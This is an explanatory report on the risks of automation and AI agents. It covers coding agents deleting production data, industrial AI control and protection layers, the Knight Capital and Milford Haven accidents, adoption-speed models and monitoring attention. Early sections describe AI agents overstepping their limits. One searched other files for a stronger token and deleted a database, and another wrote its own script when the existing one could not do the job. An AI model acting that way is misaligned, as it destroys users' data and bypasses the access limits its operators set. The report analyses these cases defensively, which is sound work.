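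On 27 October Amazon published a revised guideline for its software engineers. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) described its main point as judging engineers by outcomes rather than by the tools they use. An engineer who finds that AI doesn't help with a task can now say so without seeming reluctant to use it. This should remove one reason to use agents where they aren't needed, but it doesn't restrict what an agent can change. Amazon also still favors speed. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes an AWS team that took a new AI model from concept to public release in under a week.

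### Could a person have done the same?

Amazon defended Kiro by saying that the same problem could arise with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action", and there is plenty of evidence for this. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, meant to clear a database directory on one server and ran the command on the wrong one. He stopped it within a second or two, but it had already deleted nearly all of about 300 gigabytes, and the company's usual backups turned out not to work. Conventional automation can fail on a larger scale, as it did in the AWS outage of October 2025. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) attributes that outage to a defect in automated address management, not to AI-written code.

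Excess permissions, deletion without confirmation and backups kept beside the original data are all older than AI agents. An employee or a faulty script with the same token could have deleted the same PocketOS volume.

But the defence shows only that a person could have caused the accident, not that a person was as likely to. Crane's token had done no harm sitting in a file, because the people and programs that used it only changed domains. An ordinary script that meets a credential mismatch stops with an error message instead of searching other files for a token that works. A human programmer might search, but most would wonder why fixing a test environment required a token meant for web domains, and would probably hesitate before using it to delete storage.

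The agent's search for another route is new, and it makes old weaknesses more dangerous. In the Claude Code case, too, the existing script could not do the job, so the agent wrote one that could. This persistence is also much of what makes agents useful. A company that wants an agent to get past small obstacles without help can't expect it to stop at every restriction, so it has to make sure the agent can't bypass the important ones. The Kiro case fits this pattern less well, since engineers had apparently given the agent the access it used.

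A command typed by a person can also delete data too fast for anyone to stop it, as the GitLab engineer's did. But someone can read a conventional script before running it, and the script will do the same thing each time. An agent can choose an action and carry it out within seconds, so a person watching sees the decision at about the same time as its result. In the Claude Code case, the script removed more than 500 files a second. A human on the loop could not have stopped either deletion in time, even with full attention.

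Abdelwahab also writes that, unlike a person, an agent often fails to distinguish test systems from live ones and tends to keep going after a mistake instead of asking for help. These are a hosting company's impressions, and some of the cases don't fit them. Claude Code reported its own mistake prominently, and many people have made an outage worse while trying to fix it. Nobody has measured whether agents cause more damage than people per change to a live system.

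### Limiting what an agent can do

The most direct fix is to give the agent only the permissions its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. Permissions can restrict which systems an agent reaches and what it does there. The head of AWS argues in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. Giving it fewer matters more, because Crane was entitled to delete his own database, so an agent with all his permissions could have deleted it too.

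Eric Brandwine, an engineer in Amazon's security division, recommends giving each agent its own identity, according to Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului*. A company can then tell from its records which agent made a change and on whose behalf, and administrators can withdraw that agent's access without locking out an employee. Tokens that expire quickly also help, because an old one in a forgotten file no longer works.

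Railway now offers agents a connection with a fixed set of tools and no tokens on disk, but this protects the data only if the agent has no other way to reach it. The PocketOS agent caused the damage by bypassing Railway's newer tools, and another agent could do the same if it found a powerful token on the machine. Abdelwahab's claim that the new connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

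Narrow permissions take work to set up and sometimes block legitimate tasks, which tempts people to grant broad ones. They also can't prevent every deletion, because some tasks require an agent to delete files, as Claude Code needed to do to rebuild the test folder. Such work is safer on a separate machine or in an isolated workspace that contains only copies, with no links to the originals.

Delayed deletion limits the damage when permissions fail. The service hides the data immediately but erases it after a waiting period, so a user can restore it. After the accident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the API and began delaying the deletion of backups. Crane noticed his loss within minutes, so the delay would probably have reduced the accident to a short interruption. Two days may be too short for data that nobody looks at over a weekend, because anything an agent deletes on Friday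 afternoon is gone by Sunday afternoon. Delayed deletion also doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites with wrong values.

Backups cover both cases if they are recent and the agent cannot reach them. Keeping them on a different disk is not enough if the same token can delete both the data and the backups. A company can lose all the work done since its last backup, so with hourly copies PocketOS would have lost at most an hour of bookings instead of facing a three-month gap. Staff also need to practise restoring backups, since the GitLab engineers did not discover that their usual ones had failed until they needed one.

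Restoring a backup cannot undo some actions, such as a bank transfer or an email to every customer, so a person should approve these before they happen. Crane wants the approval to come through a channel the agent cannot use, such as a text message to the owner, because an agent that can send a deletion request can also type "DELETE" into a confirmation box. Brandwine warns that people who must approve hundreds of requests a day start approving them by reflex, so companies should require approval only for the few actions that need it.

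## How AI controls industrial plant and what stops an error becoming an accident

An explosion can't be undone the way a deleted file can be restored from a backup, so chemical plants have several layers of protection. One error should not cause an accident unless the other layers fail too. Engineers developed these layers to deal with faulty equipment and human mistakes, long before AI was used to control valves. The layers can also stop an AI system's mistakes, as long as the failure that causes a mistake doesn't disable them too.

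### The layers of a chemical plant

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates liquids with different boiling points by heating them. If liquid enters faster than it leaves, the column fills up, and in the worst case flammable liquid escapes and catches fire.

The innermost layer of protection is basic control. An instrument measures a value such as liquid level, and a controller compares it with a target and adjusts a valve to correct the difference. Most controllers use a method called PID, which bases each correction on how large the error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Some plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and gives the PID controllers new targets. The control system may also record the state of the plant and provide the operators' displays, according to *Control systems*, a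 guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

The second layer is an alarm that sounds if the level keeps rising, and an operator who then cuts the feed by hand. *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a post on a forum for automation engineers, notes that the basic control system triggers these alarms. A fault that stops the system from controlling the level may therefore also stop the alarm.

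The third layer is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. If the level gets too high, it shuts off the feed, whatever the controller or the operator is doing.

Relief valves are the fourth layer. They typically open under the pressure of the process, so they need no electricity or software. They often send the escaping material to a flare that burns it. The last layer is emergency response, such as firefighting and evacuation, which limits the harm after a release.

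AI is usually added to the innermost layer of this arrangement. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, describes three ways to use it there. The AI can suggest targets for an operator to enter, enter the targets itself, or set the valves directly. In the first case a human is in the loop, because the operator must act on each suggestion. In the other two a human is at most on the loop, supervising and able to step in.

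### The Yokogawa and JSR trial

In January and February 2022, an AI system directly controlled two valves on a distillation column for 35 days at the chemical company JSR's plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column produced butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The AI had to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible instead of fresh steam. Rain and snow could upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. PID and advanced process control could not maintain this balance, so operators had been setting both valves by hand.

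The AI used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and uses a score to learn which ones work best. It learned on a simulator that the engineers built from the plant's design information, so its early mistakes harmed nothing. The companies then checked the AI against live data and past operating data, including data from periods when something had gone wrong. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators at first typed the AI's valve settings into the control system themselves, and the AI began setting the valves without them only after that.

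The AI worked through the plant's existing control system. The companies kept the emergency shutdown equipment and the interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and nothing in their accounts suggests that the AI could change either. If the AI had pushed the column past a safety limit, the plant should therefore still have shut down. The companies had also planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned.

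Yokogawa reported that all the products met the required standards and that people had to do little more than monitor. After a maintenance shutdown, the AI resumed work at the plant, which now belonged to ENEOS Materials. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the AI in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did, with a matching cut in carbon dioxide emissions, and that it kept the column stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C.

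These results come from the company that sells the AI and a customer that helped develop it, and outsiders have no published data to check them against. The companies' accounts also differ. In the 2023 announcement, the same AI model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown, which is presented as evidence of robustness. The later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. Both can be true if the old model would also have worked, but then the year of stable operation is mostly evidence about the new one.

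During the 35 days, several operators phoned a member of staff to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. It is reassuring that they were paying attention and knew how to stop it. But they couldn't tell whether an unusual move was clever or wrong, which illustrates Bainbridge's point about monitoring a computer's decisions. The operators now feel comfortable with the AI, and one interviewee put its reliability at 100%.

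Plant staff also said they could stop the AI and go back to normal control, which for these two valves meant an experienced operator setting them by hand. The plant would need people who still know how to do that, and it could test this with a drill in which the AI is switched off. Masataka Masutani, who runs production technology at ENEOS Materials, named the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's severe challenges. The loss of these staff makes the AI more attractive, but it could also leave the plant with no one able to set the valves by hand.

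### Calculating the risk

Engineers estimate how well the layers protect a plant with layer-of-protection analysis. They start with an initiating fault, such as a controller that lets too much liquid into the column, and estimate how often it happens. They then multiply this by the probability that each layer fails when the plant needs it:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating fault × probability that layer 1 fails × probability that layer 2 fails × …

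Suppose a controller overfills a column once every 10 years, operators fail to stop it 1 time in 10, and the safety instrumented system fails 1 time in 100. The accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one every 10,000 years. If the operators can no longer respond, their probability of failure becomes 1 and the accident frequency rises to 0.001 a year, or one every 1,000 years.

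Across 1,000 such columns, the two figures amount to one accident every ten years and one every year. Both may still sound safe, because no column lasts 1,000 years. The operators at any one plant would probably never see an accident in either case, so they would be unlikely to notice the change.

By the same formula, an AI controller would have to cut faults to one every 100 years to make up for operators no longer being able to respond. If it only halved the number of faults, to one every 20 years, the column would have an accident every 2,000 years, five times as often as before.

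Field tests can hardly show that an AI controller is this reliable. The ENEOS Materials test found no problems in almost a year, but by the 3/*n* rule from the discussion of driverless cars, the AI could still cause as many as three faults a year. Showing that it causes fewer than one fault in 100 years would take about 300 years of operation without one, on a single column or across many similar ones. Simulations can add evidence, but only about conditions the engineers thought to simulate.

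### When layers fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. Otherwise, the second figure must be the probability that the safety system fails given that the operators have failed, which may be much higher than the system's average probability of failure.

The simplest way for protection layers to fail together is to share equipment. Chemical Processing's *Designing Instrumentation and Control for Process Safety* gives an example with five layers that each reduce risk by a factor of 10. Together they reduce it by a factor of 100,000 if they are independent, but only by a factor of 100 if most of them run in a single control system, because one breakdown can disable every layer in that system. Industry standards therefore don't let a plant claim a risk reduction of more than a factor of 10 for its control system, however modern it is.

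A shared sensor has a similar effect. In the overfilling example, suppose half of the safety system's failures come from a faulty level sensor that also supplies the operators' screens. When the sensor sticks at a normal reading, the safety system doesn't act and the operators see nothing wrong. Tests of each layer would still show failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, but the column would have an accident about once in 1,800 years instead of once in 10,000.

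Layers can also share an AI model. A plant might use one model both to control the liquid level and to decide which alarms are important enough to show. If the model underestimates the level, it will let in too much liquid and hide the alarm that would have revealed the mistake. Adding a second AI system to check the first helps less than the formula implies if both were trained on the same data.

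One mistaken assumption can defeat several layers of protection, even if they share no equipment. JSR's AI learned on a simulator based on the plant's design information, and engineers commonly use such information to set the limits at which a safety system acts. If the design documents overstated how much pressure a vessel could bear, an AI might learn to run it at a dangerous pressure, and the safety system would not intervene. A relief valve sized from the same documents might not help either.

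People can also disable several layers of protection for the same reason. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) describes a 1999 explosion that injured 29 people at a plant processing alumina slurry. The pressure control was in manual mode so the operator could apply more pressure and push the slurry through before it solidified. The high-pressure interlock was bypassed, which let him exceed the equipment's design pressure, and someone had disabled the relief valves. An analyst who treated these as three unrelated failures would have concluded that they almost never happen together. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* describes this as the usual pattern in accidents and gives the Bhopal disaster in India, which killed an estimated 3,000 people, as an example.

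### How the Milford Haven operators lost control

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows how a plant can lose the protection its operators provide even while they are at their posts. No AI was involved. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* traces the accident to a severe electrical storm that morning. Lightning started a fire, and the storm disturbed several units at once. Staff shut down all the cracking company's units on the site except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

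A valve at the outlet of a vessel in that unit was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the relief system to the flare, which could not handle that much liquid. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour, which ignited about 110 metres away. The explosion happened about five hours after the plant disturbances.

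An operator who trusted the screen had no reason to suspect the valve. The displays also gave no overview of the process, so it was hard to notice that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving. HSE's full investigation report of 1997 recorded 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, one every 2.4 seconds, for two operators to deal with. Nobody can work out the cause of an alarm in that time, let alone decide how to respond.

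A layer-of-protection analysis might have assumed that operators fail 1 time in 10. That could be a fair average for a single clear alarm on a quiet day, but the storm that disturbed the process also left operators least able to respond, so their chance of failing that day was much higher.

Other layers were weak too. HSE found that the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The emergency response worked. Crews cooled nearby vessels to stop the fire from spreading. The explosion had disabled the flare system, so they let the escaped fuel burn until the evening of 26 July.

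At Milford Haven, an AI controller that compared the flow into the vessel with the flow out could have detected the shut valve hours before the explosion. If it had relied on the valve's reported position instead, it would have missed the problem, as the operators did. If the AI had failed during the storm, the operators would have had to take over its tasks while dealing with the alarms.

### What British industry uses AI for

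*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually broad account of AI in hazardous workplaces. The researchers, who work at HSE, collected uses that HSE staff knew about and ran an anonymous online survey, which people in industry answered between August and November 2024, mainly through LinkedIn. After removing duplicates, wish lists and entries that only complained about AI, they had 247 uses in 14 sectors, 150 of them from the survey.

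A program sorted the uses by comparing each description with a set of categories. It was right about 84% of the time in a sample of 100. Health and safety management was the largest clear category, at 25.9%, and most of that was writing documents such as risk assessments. Control of plant or equipment made up 21.0%, monitoring of workers and workplaces 16.2%, and maintenance 3.6%. The program could not place the remaining third.

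The 21.0% is about 52 uses. The category includes AI that controls chemical processes, but also driverless quarry vehicles, warehouse robots, drones and programs that only analyse process data. Construction, transport and manufacturing contributed the most uses. Systems like the one at Yokkaichi may be only a small part of the total.

Some of the uses are close to the protective layers. Chambers and colleagues mention AI that adjusts a vessel's fill limits and monitors it for excess pressure. If the same model also runs the process, one mistake could overfill the vessel and raise the limit that should have revealed the overfilling. Respondents also used generative AI to help with hazard and operability studies, in which engineers work through what could go wrong in a process and what would stop it. AI could contribute to an accident this way without controlling any equipment, because a hazard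 missing from the study may have no alarm, safety system or relief valve designed for it.

Respondents worried that workers would rely too much on AI, pay less attention and lose safety-critical expertise. They also named wrong safety assessments, unpredictable behaviour in situations outside the training data, decisions that nobody can explain, and weaknesses that hackers could exploit. Some worried that AI systems would give too many warnings, and others that they would give too few. In its summary of the research, HSE Review (2025) lists both false alarms and systems that fail to alert operators.

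Respondents mentioned controlling these risks through human approval of safety-critical outputs, separate safety systems without AI, and automatic shutdown when an error occurs. The separate systems matter most if the worry about lost attention is justified, because human approval would weaken along with operators' response to alarms.

But the survey asked about potential risks, so it shows what people in industry worry about. It can't show how often workers have lost skills or AI has made a dangerous mistake. The participants also chose to take part, and some knew little about their own systems. Between 6% and 11% of answers about the type of technology were "don't know", depending on the category. HSE is following up one of these worries. Its listed work for 2026/27 includes research on how handing mental work to AI affects human performance in major-hazard industries.

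No public investigation appears to have attributed a serious process accident to AI control. This is only weak evidence that AI control is safe, because such accidents are rare even without AI and few plants are known to let AI set valves directly. If 100 columns had each run under AI control for five years without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as one accident per column about every 170 years. That is about 60 times the rate in the example where every layer works.

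## Why faster deployment can mean more accidents

Few plants let AI set their valves directly, so a hidden fault in such a system can harm only a few plants. If thousands of plants installed it within a year, the same fault would have far more chances to cause an accident before anyone found it. Rapid deployment can also cause more accidents when companies change their systems faster than people can check the changes, or when many companies depend on the same product and their systems all fail on the same day. But if the new system is safer than what it replaces, waiting also allows accidents that it would have prevented.

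### Growth before the first fix

Suppose a new AI system has a fault that causes accidents at a constant rate, and engineers need 12 months to notice it, trace the cause and install a fix everywhere. Exposure can be measured in unit-months, where one unit-month is one system running for one month. If there is one system at the start and the number doubles every *D* months, the exposure before the fix is

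exposure = (*D* / ln 2) × (2^(12/*D*) − 1)

Starting from one unit, use that doubles every 3 months adds up to 64.9 unit-months over a year, compared with 17.3 for use that doubles every 12 months. At the same accident rate, the faster growth leads to 3.75 times as many accidents. With one accident per 10 unit-months, that is between six and seven accidents instead of about two.

The risk per system is the same in both cases, and the faster growth brings 3.75 times as much of the benefit. The fix would have prevented the extra accidents if companies had installed the extra systems after it was available. With the faster growth, more than half of the exposure falls in the last three months, so a fix after 9 months instead of 12 would more than halve the accidents, compared with a cut of about a third with the slower growth.

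Doubling every three months is much faster than the spread of AI across US businesses, but it can happen inside one company. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where monthly spending on one coding agent rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, doubling about every two months.

### Changes that outrun checking

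In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. By April 2026, the average active developer was making 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, a 2.09-fold increase. The company also had more developers by then, so total pull requests reached 3.1 times their earlier level.

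The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company filled the gap mostly with AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total also tripled, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment, and the share of pull requests on which a person wrote something fell from about 39% to 21%.

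The researchers found no sign that quality collapsed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, as did the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These figures are weak evidence that the code was as good as before. Worse code could still be merged at the same rate if reviewers had become more lenient. Reverts count only the mistakes that someone noticed and chose to undo, and He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code would be to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than other changes, though the researchers could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones.

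Even if quality stayed the same, the company could expect 3.1 times as many changes to cause 3.1 times as many outages. To keep outages level, it would have had to cut the failure rate per change by about two-thirds.

AI may have caused only part of the increase in changes. Developers chose when to start using it, and the researchers' main estimate is that it raised each developer's output by 46%. The rest of the increase reflects trends across the company. The researchers also consider the company unusually favourable to AI because it put no limit on spending and had many new projects.

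Reviews are also scarce in some open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work. Extra checks like those Amazon placed on its critical retail systems address this problem, but they also reduce the speed that companies buy AI for.

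### The Knight Capital loss

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trades. Its system was conventional software, but the case shows how much damage one unchecked change can do when a machine acts faster than people. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

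Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which began that day. Its order-routing software, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Engineers wrote new SMARS code for the programme to replace Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counting function to another part of SMARS and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

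The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing it was safe only if every server had the new code. Starting on 27 July, technicians installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed a server. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began sending staff emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

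When the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

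Senior staff saw a large position building in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, Knight would have passed the limit in less than a second. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from.

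While Knight Capital's staff looked for the cause, the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers, so they began sending erroneous orders like the eighth.

People watching the screen could have limited the loss but not prevented it. If the positions grew evenly, disconnecting the router after one minute would still have left Knight with almost $150 million of unwanted positions, while disconnecting it after five minutes would have avoided nearly nine-tenths of the total. But Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was running. An automatic limit on the router could have stopped the orders before anyone understood them.

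According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident. Knight also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

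The Knight case is better evidence of the danger of fast machines than of hurried adoption. The exchange's programme was approved only four weeks before it began, which may have put Knight's staff under pressure, but the SEC did not blame haste, and the faulty code had been on the servers for years.

### When many firms fail together

Knight's mistake was in its own software. When many firms depend on the same supplier, a mistake by that supplier can stop all of them, as happened to the car rental firms when PocketOS lost its database.

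Suppose 100 firms each have an AI system that fails one day in 100. If the failures are independent, about one system fails on a typical day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If all the firms use the same model and every failure comes from a fault in it, all 100 systems fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. Each system fails as often as before, but the firms can no longer help one another. A hospital whose system fails can usually send patients to another hospital, but not if that hospital's system has failed too.

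The best-known example comes from conventional software. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Because the company had sent the update to all its customers at once, it had no chance to catch the fault in a small group first.

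When a company hosts an AI model, a faulty change to it can affect every customer. Rapid adoption adds to the danger because many firms depend on a model before any of them has used it for long. But a large supplier may have better engineers than its customers, and, as with Waymo's taxis, one update can remove a fault everywhere. Sharing a supplier can therefore reduce the average number of failures while making the worst incidents much more severe.

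### The economic case for gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a mathematical model of how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might be dangerous. The economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back to the old technology.

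A planner who counts all of society's gains and losses should adopt the new technology in a sector when

α*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. *N* and *O* are the quality of the new and old technologies, and *α* measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that the new technology is dangerous, *λ* is the rate at which a disaster arrives if it is dangerous, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the cost of being stuck, in today's money: the output the old technology would have produced, plus the amount by which the damage, *δ*, exceeds the new technology's output. The discount rate is *ρ*, and the two *g* terms are the technologies' growth rates.

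If sectors can always switch back, *η* is zero and so is the whole right side. The planner then adopts the new technology wherever it is more productive. If switching back may be impossible, waiting is worthwhile because each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the probability that the technology is dangerous starts at 20%. By the paper's formula, it falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster.

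Sectors differ in how much damage they would suffer, so a social planner would start with those where a disaster would do the least harm. Firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, if the sectors that would harm others most have the least to lose. A uniform tax on using the technology slows adoption but can't correct the order. A regulator could instead ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough, and leave the others free to use it.

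In the numerical example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows slightly faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows much faster. Faster growth delays adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. When the possible damage is small, faster growth instead justifies quicker adoption.

These numbers depend on assumptions and should not be taken as forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling a survey estimate of the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence, and they assumed yearly damage of one to five times a sector's output. Even the least risky sector would wait about 18 years to adopt the new technology under the slower growth, partly because it starts out no better than the old one. They had in mind damage such as disinformation and mass unemployment, which is far more serious than a deleted database. But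 the argument about being unable to switch back also applies to operational accidents, since a company may no longer have anyone who can do the work by hand.

### The case for speed

The safety argument for faster deployment is strongest when people are already dying under existing methods. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares early and late introduction of driverless cars in 500 scenarios. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the near term in most.

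In one scenario, people can buy driverless cars in 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In a second scenario, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040, and the cars save 580,000 lives. Most of the difference probably comes from the 20 extra years of human driving, since the cars become nearly perfect only five years later in the second scenario.

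The model assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers from the first day. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to establish this. Kalra also warned that public anger over one crash could halt the industry, and concluded that the best time to introduce the cars was probably between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a driverless vehicle company and said that this had no influence on the work.

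Another argument for fast deployment is that some faults appear only in use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objected that in Acemoglu and Lensman's model society learns about the danger by waiting, even if few firms use the technology. In his own model, society learns only by using the technology, and more use makes a hidden harm more likely to appear.

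Suppose a system brings a benefit of 1 per period, but there is a 40% chance that it is harmful and also causes damage of 3 per period. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average, since 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, but full use reveals whether it is harmful. If companies can then stop using a harmful system, they have a 60% chance of gaining 1 in the next period, so the expected total is +0.4 (ignoring any discount for later benefits). If they can't stop, they also have a 40% chance of losing another 2, and the expected total falls to −0.4. Companies should therefore adopt the system immediately if they can stop using it later, and not at all if they can't. Gans finds that when harm is somewhat less likely, starting with partial adoption can be best even if companies can't switch back.

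### Which facts decide

The disagreement over faster deployment depends partly on whether the new system is safer than what it replaces. Waymo's record suggests that delaying its taxis would lead to some additional injuries. There is no comparable evidence for coding agents, and the main published gain from the AI at Yokkaichi was lower steam use, so delay in those cases would mostly cost money.

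The number of accidents also depends on how long a fix takes once the fault has appeared. If the fault in the earlier example appeared after a fixed amount of use and engineers could fix it immediately, fast and slow growth would lead to the same number of accidents. But if it appears after 5 unit-months of use and the fix takes another six months, a system whose use doubles every 3 months accumulates 33 unit-months before the fix, against about 14 for one whose use doubles every 12 months. Learning from use therefore narrows the gap between fast and slow growth only from 3.75 times to 2.3 times.

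A company that can stop using an AI system may still be unable to undo the harm the system has caused. A city can take driverless taxis off the road in a day, but it can't reverse the deaths they have already caused. Fast adoption is easiest to justify for work such as drafting web pages, where a company can reverse both the adoption and most of the mistakes. It is hardest to justify for a chemical plant that no longer has people who can run it without AI.

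A limited release can teach some of what a full release would, with much less exposure to accidents. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, proposes that regulators either approve an AI system immediately or require a trial with a limited number of users, then use the results to decide on a wider release. In their model, each additional user provides less information than the one before. A small trial will still miss rare failures, and it can't show what happens when thousands of firms lose the same system at once.

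A gradual rollout also exposes a fault only if the conditions that trigger it occur during the rollout. Knight installed its new code in stages over several days, but the orders that activated Power Peg did not arrive until the morning of 1 August.

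## Why people miss the failures of automation they monitor

A gradual rollout limits the harm from a fault only if somebody notices it, and companies usually assign a person to watch for faults. Psychologists have found three reasons why these people miss failures. Their attention declines during long, uneventful watches. They miss rare faults more often than common ones, even when they are looking for them. They also let the machine's output, or the lack of an alarm, replace their own check, which psychologists call automation bias. These problems often occur together but need different remedies. A rest break may restore attention, for example, but a rested reviewer may still accept a wrong recommendation.

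### Attention during a long watch

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring comes from research by Norman Mackworth, who began studying attention for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s. Radar operators were missing targets late in their watches. Mackworth's participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, and had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance.

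Most operators also have other work to do, which causes a different kind of inattention. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

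After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for participants whose automation kept changing in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well and the pattern of reliability made no difference. This suggests that participants missed failures because they had moved their attention to the steering and the fuel when the automated task seemed predictable, not because they had become unable to see them. But the sessions lasted only half an hour, so they can't show whether someone with no other work could monitor a chemical plant all night.

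Giving people the task back from time to time may be a better way to keep them alert than making the automation unreliable on purpose. In 1996 Parasuraman, Molloy and Mustapha Mouloua found that participants who took over the monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment caught more failures after the automation resumed.

### Rare faults and the sensitivity index

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task much like screening luggage at an airport. When half the images contained a tool, the participants missed 7% of the tools. When one image in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30%.

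There are two possible explanations. People may become worse at telling the images apart, or they may become more reluctant to report a tool. Researchers separate these with two measurements. The hit rate is the share of real faults that a person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the person wrongly reports as faults. The sensitivity index, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), combines them:

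*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

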